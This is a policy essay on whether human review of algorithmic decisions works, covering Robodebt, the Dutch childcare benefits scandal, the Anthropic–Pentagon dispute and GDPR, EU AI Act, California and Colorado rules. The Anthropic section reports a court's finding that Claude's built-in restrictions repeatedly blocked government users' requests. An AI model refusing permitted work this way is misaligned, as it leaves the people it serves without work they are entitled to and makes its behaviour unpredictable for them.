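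The agency in the example would have to show how often its system errs, how many of those errors reviewers catch, and how many correct outputs they change to wrong ones. It would learn before launch that reviewing every output makes the results worse. It could then have reviewers check only doubtful cases, improve the system or abandon it. If the rule required only a reviewer, the agency could launch the system without learning this.

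A practical weakness of Green's proposal is that a system can pass its tests and fail later, because the people it judges change or reviewers become less vigilant. The agency would miss this if it approved the system once and stopped measuring. Democratic approval also suits a welfare office better than a private insurer, although a regulator could demand the same evidence from an insurer. Like Green's proposal, Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision puts the duty on the institution, but Green also asks whether the institution should use an algorithm at all.

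The proposal still allows human review where it works, but it shifts the burden of proof so that a deployer can no longer cite a reviewer as evidence that its system is safe.

### What accuracy studies leave out

Human review also serves purposes other than accuracy. Faas and colleagues give practical, ethical and legal reasons for it, including accountability and keeping human judgment in decisions that affect people's lives. Someone refused a benefit may want to appeal to a person who can hear new facts, get an explanation, and know who is responsible. Vaccaro and colleagues compare performance on tasks, so their analyses cannot show whether people get any of this. Evidence that human review does not improve accuracy also would not refute the claim that people are owed a human judgment in some decisions.

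The reply is strongest for appeals. Experiments usually give the person and the machine the same information, so they don't measure the benefit of new facts from the claimant. An appeal also works a little like selective review, because people who file one often have reason to think the decision was wrong.

Explanation and responsibility are harder to secure by requiring a signature. A reviewer who has followed the machine without understanding its output can only repeat its explanation or make one up. Holding that reviewer responsible creates a moral crumple zone. Faas and colleagues cite four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see what is wrong, control over one's own actions, and the motivation to do the job well. A reviewer needs much the same things to explain a decision honestly or be fairly held responsible for it.

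None of these purposes requires a person to check all 1,000 decisions. An agency could offer a hearing to everyone who asks for one, have staff who understand the system explain its decisions, and make a named senior official answer for its error rate. That official would have chosen the system and could withdraw it, which the reviewer usually cannot do.

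## Whether the state protects human agency when it is the user of AI

Governments run hybrid decision systems too, and their reasons to skimp on review are similar to those of the firms that proponents of the market-failure argument want the state to correct. A welfare office saves money when software replaces caseworkers, its claimants cannot go elsewhere, and it loses little from a mistake unless somebody appeals. Voters can punish a government much as customers can punish a firm, but people on benefits are an often unpopular minority.

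Governments write exemptions for themselves. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to provide human oversight of "high-impact" AI, but it let each agency's chief AI officer waive the requirement. A government can also use its power as a customer or lawmaker to make firms accept less human control than they want.

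### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia's Department of Human Services began looking for welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, started as a budget measure, according to the 2023 report of a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

The robodebt software compared the yearly income on a person's tax records with the earnings the person had declared to the welfare agency each fortnight. If the two did not match and the person did not supply payslips or bank records, it spread the yearly income evenly across the fortnights. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year without claiming benefits, then claimed benefits for the other half while earning nothing. Averaging turns this into $500 a fortnight all year. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar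 earned above $150, the software finds an overpayment of $175 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and the student gets a bill for $2,275 despite owing nothing. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that the method assumed steady earnings, which is especially wrong for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

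Before Robodebt, compliance officers investigated such mismatches themselves, sometimes by asking employers for records. Robodebt removed most of that work. The person who received the letter had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier, so the department had in effect made that person responsible for checking the software. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm.

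The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Many people tried to stop Robodebt. APRA, Australia's financial regulator, summarises the commission's findings in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), which notes that the scheme was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the scheme survived several official inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. Each decision settled only one person's case, and the department did not appeal, so no higher court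 could make a binding ruling.

In November 2019, a Federal Court case that Deanna Amato brought with help from Victoria Legal Aid forced the government to announce that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. Days later, the government conceded in court that Amato's debt had no valid basis. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the total of the unlawful debts.

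A legal duty to have an officer check each debt would probably have spared many of these people, since an officer who asked for payslips would have seen the problem. But the department used income averaging for more than four years even though it was already unlawful, so another legal duty would have helped only if someone could enforce it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Human review did not stop the Dutch tax authority from ruining thousands of families. The authority paid part of parents' childcare costs in advance. From 2013, a self-learning model scored applications for these payments by their risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the model treated lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

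The software selected people for scrutiny, but officials did much of the damage afterwards. If parents had made a small mistake in their paperwork, or could not prove that they had paid their share of the childcare costs, the authority often demanded back the whole year's benefit. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. Officials initially estimated that about 26,000 parents had been wrongly accused, and the compensation scheme later recognised more than 40,000 victims.

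No single institution stopped it. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing for documents. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing demands for years, until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" and blamed lawmakers and judges as well as officials. The cabinet resigned the following month.

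A law that merely required a human in the loop would have made little difference in the Netherlands, because the authority could have shown that an official reviewed each flagged application. But the officials lacked the information to question the score, which Wagner lists as a sign of quasi-automation. Even a well-informed official would have been applying a cruel rule. Meaningful review of individual cases cannot correct a harsh policy unless the reviewer has the power to depart from it.

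### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

In the Australian and Dutch cases, governments reduced the role of human judgment in their own decisions. In 2026 the US Department of Defense excluded a developer that wanted to limit the department's use of AI without human control.

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the department always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and the dispute moved quickly in the new year:

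- **24 February 2026:** Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.
- **27 February:** After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.
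- **9 March:** Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two different laws.
- **26 March:** Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law.
- **27 August:** Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and struck down the designation before her, along with the wider bans.
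- **25 September:** The Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

Neither case is over. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists the government's appeal in the California case as still open in October. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the Washington case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

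In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argues that today's AI is too unreliable to control fully autonomous weapons, but accepts that such weapons "may prove critical" to national defence. Anthropic is therefore not demanding that a person always decide when to kill. Amodei also argues that a promise to obey the law offers too little protection against surveillance because the law is out of date. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

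The department replied that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance, DW reported. Its main objection was to a company having a say in military decisions at all. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, defends this view. It says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

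The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) agreed that this uncertainty was a security risk. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute had arisen over whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude's use in a military operation overseas. The majority worried about models "shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. It found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

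Lin saw the dispute very differently. One well-known set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude. The limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance were only contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used the model. She also doubted that the government feared sabotage, because Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude just before labelling the company a risk, and the department kept negotiating with it afterwards.

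The government has a good argument that elected leaders, not a software company, should decide how the armed forces fight. But that argument justifies buying from another company more easily than it justifies labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic's lawyer made this point at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic now argues the September ruling exposes other American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

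The dispute offers evidence for both self-regulation and state mandates. Anthropic continued to require human control even though it says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) notes. But if Hegseth was right that other suppliers had raised no such concerns, one company's refusal only changes which software the department buys.

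The department's own directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the department can rewrite its directive, just as a company can rewrite its terms. A limit set by Congress would be harder to remove, and it would answer the objection that nobody elected Anthropic.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The federal government has also tried to stop the states from regulating AI. Federal law can override state law on the same subject, which lawyers call pre-emption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

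On 11 December 2025, after another attempt in Congress had failed, Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states, and called for a draft bill to set a single national standard.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress, or an agency using powers Congress gave it, can pre-empt one, although a court can also strike down a state law that violates the Constitution. Companies can bring constitutional challenges themselves, as xAI did against Colorado. The order alone therefore left state laws in force, and states have continued to regulate. California adopted its law on automated discipline and dismissal in September 2026, and Colorado was still taking testimony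 on its draft rules in October.

Supporters of one national rule point out that a developer sells the same model in all 50 states, and that complying with many different laws is hardest for small firms. A state as large as California can also effectively set the rules for people who have no vote there. Supporters add that differing state laws could slow American companies as they compete with China.

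Opponents reply that a single rule is an improvement only if it protects people. The ban the House passed in 2025 would have blocked state protections without replacing them with federal ones. States can also try different approaches and drop those that fail, which is valuable when nobody is sure what kind of human review works.

The case for a national rule is strongest for how developers build and test their models, because one model serves the whole country. It is much weaker for how deployers review decisions, because American insurers already follow each state's insurance law and employers follow each state's employment law. A state rule about who must read an insurance claim adds one more requirement to rules that already vary by state.

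### State laws that bind government agencies

Trump's order says that the proposed national standard should leave states free to regulate their own purchase and use of AI. Several already do:

- **Maryland** passed a law in 2024 that requires state agencies to keep an inventory of their high-risk AI systems and assess the systems' impact.
- **Kentucky** passed a law in 2025 that has its central technology office set standards and keep a register of high-risk systems. Agencies must tell the public when they use such a system to make decisions about citizens or businesses.
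- **Texas** requires its agencies to inventory their AI systems and has a code of ethics for them that covers human oversight. Another Texas law prohibits government bodies from using AI for social scoring.
- **Montana** passed a law in 2025 that requires a responsible person to review AI recommendations or decisions that could affect someone's rights, duties or privileges. The reviewer must be able to reject or change them.

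An inventory mainly addresses secrecy. It might have exposed the Dutch model sooner, because parents did not know that software had scored them. It would have helped much less with Robodebt, which was notorious within 18 months. An impact assessment could have helped in Australia, but only if it had tested whether the debts were accurate and lawful, and if somebody outside the department had read it.

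Montana's duty comes closest to meaningful human review because it gives the reviewer authority over the result. But the reviewer also needs time and information, and without them would be in much the same position as the Dutch officials.

### What would make the state a credible guardian

A government that misuses AI in its welfare office can still regulate insurers well. Different agencies usually do the two jobs, and an insurance regulator saves no money when an insurer's doctors skim the files they review. Robodebt is therefore a poor argument against requiring careful review from private firms, though it is a much better one against trusting an agency to supervise itself.

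Courts can supervise an agency if people can reach them and their rulings apply beyond a single case. Australia's tribunals reached the right answer about averaging long before the Federal Court case, but the department could keep losing individual cases without changing its practice. A rule requiring an agency to appeal such a decision or change its practice would have prevented this. Amato also needed legal aid, since few people can afford to take a government to court over a welfare debt.

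Judges are not always willing to correct the state. The Council of State spent years upholding demands that it later abandoned. Courts are especially reluctant when a government invokes national security. In April, the Washington court refused to suspend the designation of Anthropic. Its reasoning, quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict. People affected by military or surveillance systems may be in a weaker position than Anthropic, because they may never learn that the government used AI against them.

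An independent regulator can act without waiting for a victim to sue. The Robodebt commission recommended a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions in government. The commission also wanted agencies to tell people when they are subject to an automated decision and how to challenge it, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The national body would need the power to demand internal documents, since the commission found that officials had misled the ombudsman who investigated Robodebt in 2017.

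A regulator would also need the power to suspend a state system. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its unlawful use of nationality data, but the fine came after the harm. Such a fine moves money from one public account to another and gives officials little reason to be careful. An order to stop using the software would be a stronger deterrent because it would threaten the savings that made the software attractive.

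Lawmakers could hold public agencies to the same duties as private deployers. Lawmakers would then have a reason to write requirements that work, because their own agencies would have to pay for reviewers and publish error rates.

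## What current laws require of the human

Several laws already give a person a role in decisions that software helps to make. They differ most in when they apply. Some apply only when software decides alone, so a deployer can avoid them by adding a human reviewer. Others apply whenever software influences the result, so someone must decide how much influence counts and who has to prove it.

| Law | Applies from | Trigger | The person's role | Enforcement |
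|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | May 2018 | A decision based "solely" on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Intervene when the decision subject asks | Data protection authorities, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, and private suits |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22C | February 2026 | A significant decision without "meaningful human involvement" | Intervene when the decision subject asks | UK data protection regulator and private suits |
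| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | December 2027 | A high-risk system, such as one for hiring or credit | Monitor the system, with the power to override or stop it | National authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| SB 1120 (California) | January 2025 | A health insurer's use of software to review medical necessity | A qualified clinician makes every refusal | State insurance regulators |
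| Privacy-agency rules (California) | January 2027 | Software that replaces human decision-making | Hear an appeal, unless the business offers an opt-out | State privacy agency and attorney general |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado) | January 2027 | Software that "materially influences" a decision | Review an adverse decision on request | State attorney general only |

California's SB 947, on discipline and dismissal, follows in July 2027.

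### Laws that apply only when software decides alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation may still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

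The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a gap. If a bank employee clicks to confirm software's recommendation to refuse a loan, and that click counts as human involvement, Article 22 no longer applies. The borrower then loses the right to have a person review the application, on the assumption that the employee already has, and is worse off than if the software had decided alone. Quasi-automation can therefore let a deployer avoid legal duties as well as save reviewers' time.

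In 2018, European regulators tried to close the gap with guidance that requires the person to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Courts can enforce that reading. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the closures, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

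In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant could be left unprotected, because SCHUFA's score would not count as a decision, the bank's decision might involve an employee, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

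After SCHUFA, a nominal reviewer at the bank no longer protects the scoring agency. But the court did not say how much reliance is "strong", and its reasoning, which concerned two companies, is harder to apply when one company both builds the tool and makes the decision, as Cigna did with PxDx. A claimant would also want to show how often employees depart from the score, but usually only the deployer has those records.

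Since February 2026, organisations in the UK have been free to make solely automated decisions for most purposes, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. But Article 22C requires them to tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The new law also defines a solely automated decision as one with no *meaningful* human involvement, and requires organisations to consider how far profiling produced the result. Having a person approve a decision without properly reviewing it should therefore no longer exempt it from the safeguards.

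The simplest software could be subject to the fewest safeguards if the UK regulator's view of what counts as a decision prevails. *Algorithmic Bosses*, a set of slides comparing these laws, gives the regulator's view that there is no "decision" where there is no "consideration", as with binary eligibility criteria. PxDx works in much the same way.

SB 947 bars only sole reliance on automated systems, a trigger similar to Article 22's. At a warehouse like Amazon's in Baltimore, the law's effect would depend on whether a decision counts as human when a supervisor confirms every warning without looking into it.

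*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the California privacy agency's rules cover software only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The employment law firm Littler points out that the rules do not apply to an employer's software if its staff meet this test. The firm also doubts that such involvement is practical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs.

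Where the rules apply, a business must either let people opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. An exception covers software used in hiring or admissions only to assess ability to perform, provided it works and does not unlawfully discriminate. The rules also exclude insurance, public benefits, and companies below certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue. These exclusions spare many small firms, but they also leave out several of the settings where people are least able to go elsewhere.

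### Duties that do not depend on who decides

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to a high-risk system even if a person makes every final decision. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, decide not to follow that output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU lawmakers postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits.

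In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14 mostly requires a person on the loop. It doesn't entitle each applicant to a human decision, although for certain kinds of biometric identification, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. That is a sensible precaution, but the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did not lead professionals to favour the fair model.

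The AI Act would not cover a case like van Terheyden's. Its list of high-risk uses includes setting prices and assessing risk for health insurance, but not a private insurer's decisions on individual claims.

Under California's SB 1120, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may refuse care as medically unnecessary, and that person must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. The law applies to reviews both before and after treatment. A doctor who signed a batch of refusals without opening the files would break the law. An insurer may still let software approve requests without human review, since a wrongful approval does the patient no harm.

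SB 1120 requires more of the individual reviewer than any European rule does, but it sets no minimum time for a review. It also cannot cover many people insured through work, because federal law largely exempts a plan from state insurance rules when the employer pays the claims itself.

### Colorado's definition of meaningful human review

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before the first version had taken effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, has the most detailed definition of human review among these laws. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision, and must meet four further conditions:

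- The reviewer considers the relevant primary evidence that is available.
- The reviewer has training in how to conduct the review.
- The reviewer does not default to the software's output.
- The reviewer has enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

The first condition is the easiest to check, because computer systems usually record whether somebody opened a file. This condition would rule out signing batches of denials without reading them. It is much harder to establish whether a reviewer "defaults" to the output, because a reviewer who rarely disagrees with it may not be defaulting.

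Compared with Wagner's signs of quasi-automation, the definition covers information, qualification and authority well, but it doesn't mention time, speed targets or other pressure from the employer. A reviewer could formally meet all four conditions while a manager ranks staff by how many cases they close.

The fourth condition depends on the developer, who often knows things about the software that the deployer doesn't. The law therefore requires developers to give deployers a description of the software's known limitations and, where human review applies, instructions for it. Both must keep, for three years, the records needed to show compliance. The law does not list review times or overrides among those records, although these are the figures outsiders most lack.

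Colorado's law covers education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. The state's new rules add loan servicing and debt collection to financial services by name, so a borrower's protection continues after the lender has granted the loan, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan notes that the law has no size threshold and applies to non-profits too.

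### The presumption that a visible score mattered

Colorado's duties apply only if the software "materially influences" the decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A rejected applicant can hardly prove either, since both depend on what happened inside the employer's office. The attorney general's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, therefore require the employer to prove that the software did not materially influence the decision.

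Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the central wording. The rules presume that an output influenced a decision if it gives "a rank, score, classification, recommendation" about a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. In practice, if a recruiter saw the score, the state assumes the score mattered. The employer can rebut this with evidence about whoever made the decision:

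- They independently reviewed substantial information other than the output.
- They had the time reasonably necessary to do so.
- They had the authority to carry out their own review.
- They had the relevant expertise.

Evidence that the employer decided against the software's output also helps. Time, which the statute left out, thus returns as part of the proof.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else, the presumption stands. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which Staney quotes, concludes that merely pointing to a human who made the final decision does not rebut the presumption.

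If an employer rebuts the presumption, the law doesn't cover its software for that decision, so the applicant has no right to a notice or an appeal. As in California's privacy rules, careful review before the decision takes the place of rights afterwards. The presumption determines only whether the law applies, not whether anyone discriminated.

If software ranks 500 applicants for a job and a recruiter reads only the top 20 applications, the software alone has in effect rejected the other 480, so even a law with a "solely automated" trigger should protect them. If the recruiter then interviews five of the 20 and turns down the other 15, the recruiter's reading would probably take those 15 rejections outside Article 22 in the EU. Colorado's law would protect those 15 applicants unless the employer could show that the recruiter had spent enough time on each application and considered more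 than the ranking.

Employers might respond by keeping better records, which would be useful in itself. They might also hide the score until the recruiter has reached a view, since the presumption applies only if someone sees the output before or during the decision. That would be good too, as long as the recruiter doesn't then change their answer to match the score.

### Objections from business and from consumer groups

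The US Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier version of the presumption, in the October draft, which counted an output as influential if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker had reviewed it and it was "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer as the software would still trigger the presumption, so the draft would penalise accuracy.

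Arithmetic supports the Chamber. Suppose a manager makes yes-or-no decisions without relying on the software and gets 95% of them right. If the software is also right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent of the manager's, the two agree in about 90% of cases. If the software is right only 60% of the time, they agree in 59%. The more accurate software would trigger the October presumption far more often, even though the manager ignored the software in both cases.

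Crenshaw also complains that the draft removed the incentive to conduct human review. This is less convincing, because the same draft let employers rebut the presumption by showing an independent review, so an employer that stopped reviewing would give up its best defence. The real burden is that employers who review carefully would also have to document that they did.

Under the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the test depends on the type of output and whether the deployer saw it. The wording does not mention agreement with the outcome. Disagreement now counts as evidence for the employer. That evidence would add little if the rules still presumed influence only when the person and the software agreed, so the attorney general appears to have dropped the test the Chamber disliked.

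The Chamber may dislike the result, since the presumption now seems to cover every visible score, whether or not the decision matched it. Some of the penalty on accuracy also remains. In the example, a manager with the poor software contradicts it in 41% of cases, which produces plenty of helpful evidence, while a manager with the good software contradicts it in about 10%. An employer could even overrule a few sound recommendations to improve its records. Evidence of an independent review is a much better test because it doesn't depend on how often the person and the software agree.

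The Chamber wanted the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent analysis to be the legal test. The final rules keep much of that list, but as matters for the employer to prove. Crenshaw also describes the statute as requiring only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. This omits the duties to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output, which come from the statute, not the attorney general.

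Consumer groups made the opposite complaint. EPIC and its partners called the October draft a positive step but warned that several provisions would let deployers evade their responsibilities. The final text only partly addresses this concern. Employers carry the burden of proof and can't meet it just by stating that a human made the decision. But they can still fall outside the law by rebutting the presumption, largely with records they write themselves. PYMNTS reports that the rules also set out when a company may decline a request for human review.

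Both sides could have predicted some of this, because the attorney general can clarify a statute but cannot rewrite it, and the legislature had already decided to require review only to the extent commercially reasonable.

### What a rejected person can ask for

A deployer covered by the law must first give notice that it uses the software, which it can do with a prominent public notice. More specific duties begin when the decision goes against somebody. Under the statute and the adopted rules, the timetable runs as follows:

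| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Explain the decision and the software's role in it | 30 days after the decision |
| Answer a request for further information | 15 days |
| Confirm a request for human review | 10 days |
| Complete the human review | 45 days |

These deadlines suit some decisions better than others. A deployer that uses all its time could finish a review 75 days after the original decision, not counting the time the person takes to request it. That may be tolerable for a refused loan. But by then an employer will usually have filled the job, and a tenant will have had to find somewhere else to live, so reconsideration may come too late to get the person the job or the home.

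The person can also correct factual errors in the data behind the decision. This would have helped someone like Catherine Taylor, whose background check was wrong. But the statute does not require deployers to correct opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can correct a wrong date of employment, but not a model's prediction that people with career gaps make poor employees.

Under the rule that Staney quotes, AI "may not assist" in the requested review. This prevents a deployer from using one model's output to answer a complaint about another, and it protects the reviewer from further automation bias. But it also rules out tools like the assistant that helped reviewers check default judgments. A ban only on software that recommends an outcome would have kept most of the benefit while letting reviewers use a tool to find the right page in a long file.

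The most important limit is that deployers must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute does not define. It makes more sense as a limit on extreme cases, such as thousands of identical requests generated by a program, than as a rule that a review must pay for itself. Such a rule would reproduce the market failure the law is supposed to correct.

Review on request is fairly cheap. Suppose an employer rejects 10,000 applicants and 5% of them ask for a review, the share that Cigna expected to appeal a PxDx denial. At 20 minutes each, the 500 reviews take about 167 hours. At $60 an hour, they cost about $10,000, compared with $200,000 for reviewing everyone. A large employer would find it hard to call $10,000 commercially unreasonable, though a small charity with one recruiter might have a better argument. But people who don't know their rights, or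 who doubt that asking will help, get no review.

### Whom the Colorado law leaves out

The Colorado law lists insurance and health care among its subjects but does little for patients whose insurers refuse to pay. It treats insurers as compliant if they are subject to a separate Colorado law on unfair discrimination by algorithms. That law addresses bias, so it is a poor substitute for human review of a patient's file. Most of the new law's duties also do not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including hospitals and health insurers, except in employment decisions.

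A Colorado patient in van Terheyden's position would therefore probably gain no right to meaningful human review from SB 26-189, although a nurse whom the same insurer turned down for a job would. On the four criteria for a critical sector, a patient seeking coverage for serious treatment should have the stronger right to review. The legislature may have wanted to avoid duplicating existing health and insurance rules, but the exemption makes sense only if those rules guarantee a real review.

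The law covers public benefits but defines a deployer as "a person doing business in Colorado". A state welfare office could argue that it doesn't do business in the ordinary sense. If a court accepted that argument, the law would bind a contractor that screens claimants but possibly not the agency that refuses them.

Other exemptions depend on what the software does. A tool that only summarises or organises information for a person is exempt as long as it produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result. This boundary will be hard to enforce as language models improve. A summary that leads with an applicant's dismissal from a previous job and omits the reason can influence a recruiter as much as a low score.

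The Chamber asked for another exemption for tools that apply fixed criteria chosen by people, arguing that such tools exercise no discretion. That is true of the software, but somebody still chose the criteria, and a person affected by the decision may need a human precisely because the criteria do not fit their case. PxDx would have a good claim to this exemption, and Robodebt's averaging formula might too.

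### Enforcement so far

Europe has the longest enforcement record. People can sue under Article 22 of the GDPR, as the Uber drivers did, and regulators can impose fines. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to properly explain automated refusals of credit card applications when customers asked. Both cases began with people who suspected that software had decided against them. That is easier to suspect when an account suddenly closes than when a letter carries a reviewer's signature.

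Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. The start date was disputed. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules, and Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also pressed the attorney general about the short timetable at the October hearing. The attorney general's department had offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Crenshaw replied that such a promise does not bind anyone later.

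A lawsuit may delay enforcement further. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI, the developer of Grok, sued in April 2026 over the earlier version of the law. According to Staney, a court order in that case stops the state from enforcing the law until two weeks after the judge rules. Staney also describes the new rules as adopted but not yet final. Companies still have reason to prepare, because the duties begin in January even if penalties start later.

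When enforcement begins, the penalties will be weaker than they look. A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, and Colorado's consumer protection law allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. But if the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company first gets 60 days to do so. A company that skimps on review and complies only after getting caught may therefore pay nothing for the months it skimped. In the game between two insurers, an expected penalty close to zero would leave both skimming.

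The attorney general need not offer a cure period to a company that violates the law knowingly or repeatedly, and the cure provision expires in 2030. Because the rules describe in detail what a proper review involves, a large employer will find it increasingly hard to claim that it broke the law unknowingly.

SB 26-189 creates no new right for individuals to sue, so they depend on the attorney general to enforce it. They can still sue under existing laws, including those against discrimination, and companies cannot defend themselves by blaming the software. But an applicant who cannot show discrimination has no claim under the statute, even if the reviewer never opened the file. California's privacy rules have a similar limit, because the underlying statute lets individuals sue only over data breaches.

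This makes the law depend heavily on one office. For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to carry out the law, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. The department has other staff, and the law will be in force for only half of that year, but one employee working 0.4 of full time cannot inspect many employers' review logs. Most people who receive a careless review will also not know that they have anything to report.

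From January 2028, the attorney general must report to the legislature each year how many cases the office has brought, how many cure periods it has offered and how many companies failed to cure violations in time. The statute does not require the report to include how long human reviewers spent on each decision or how often they changed the result.

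## How to design a requirement for critical sectors

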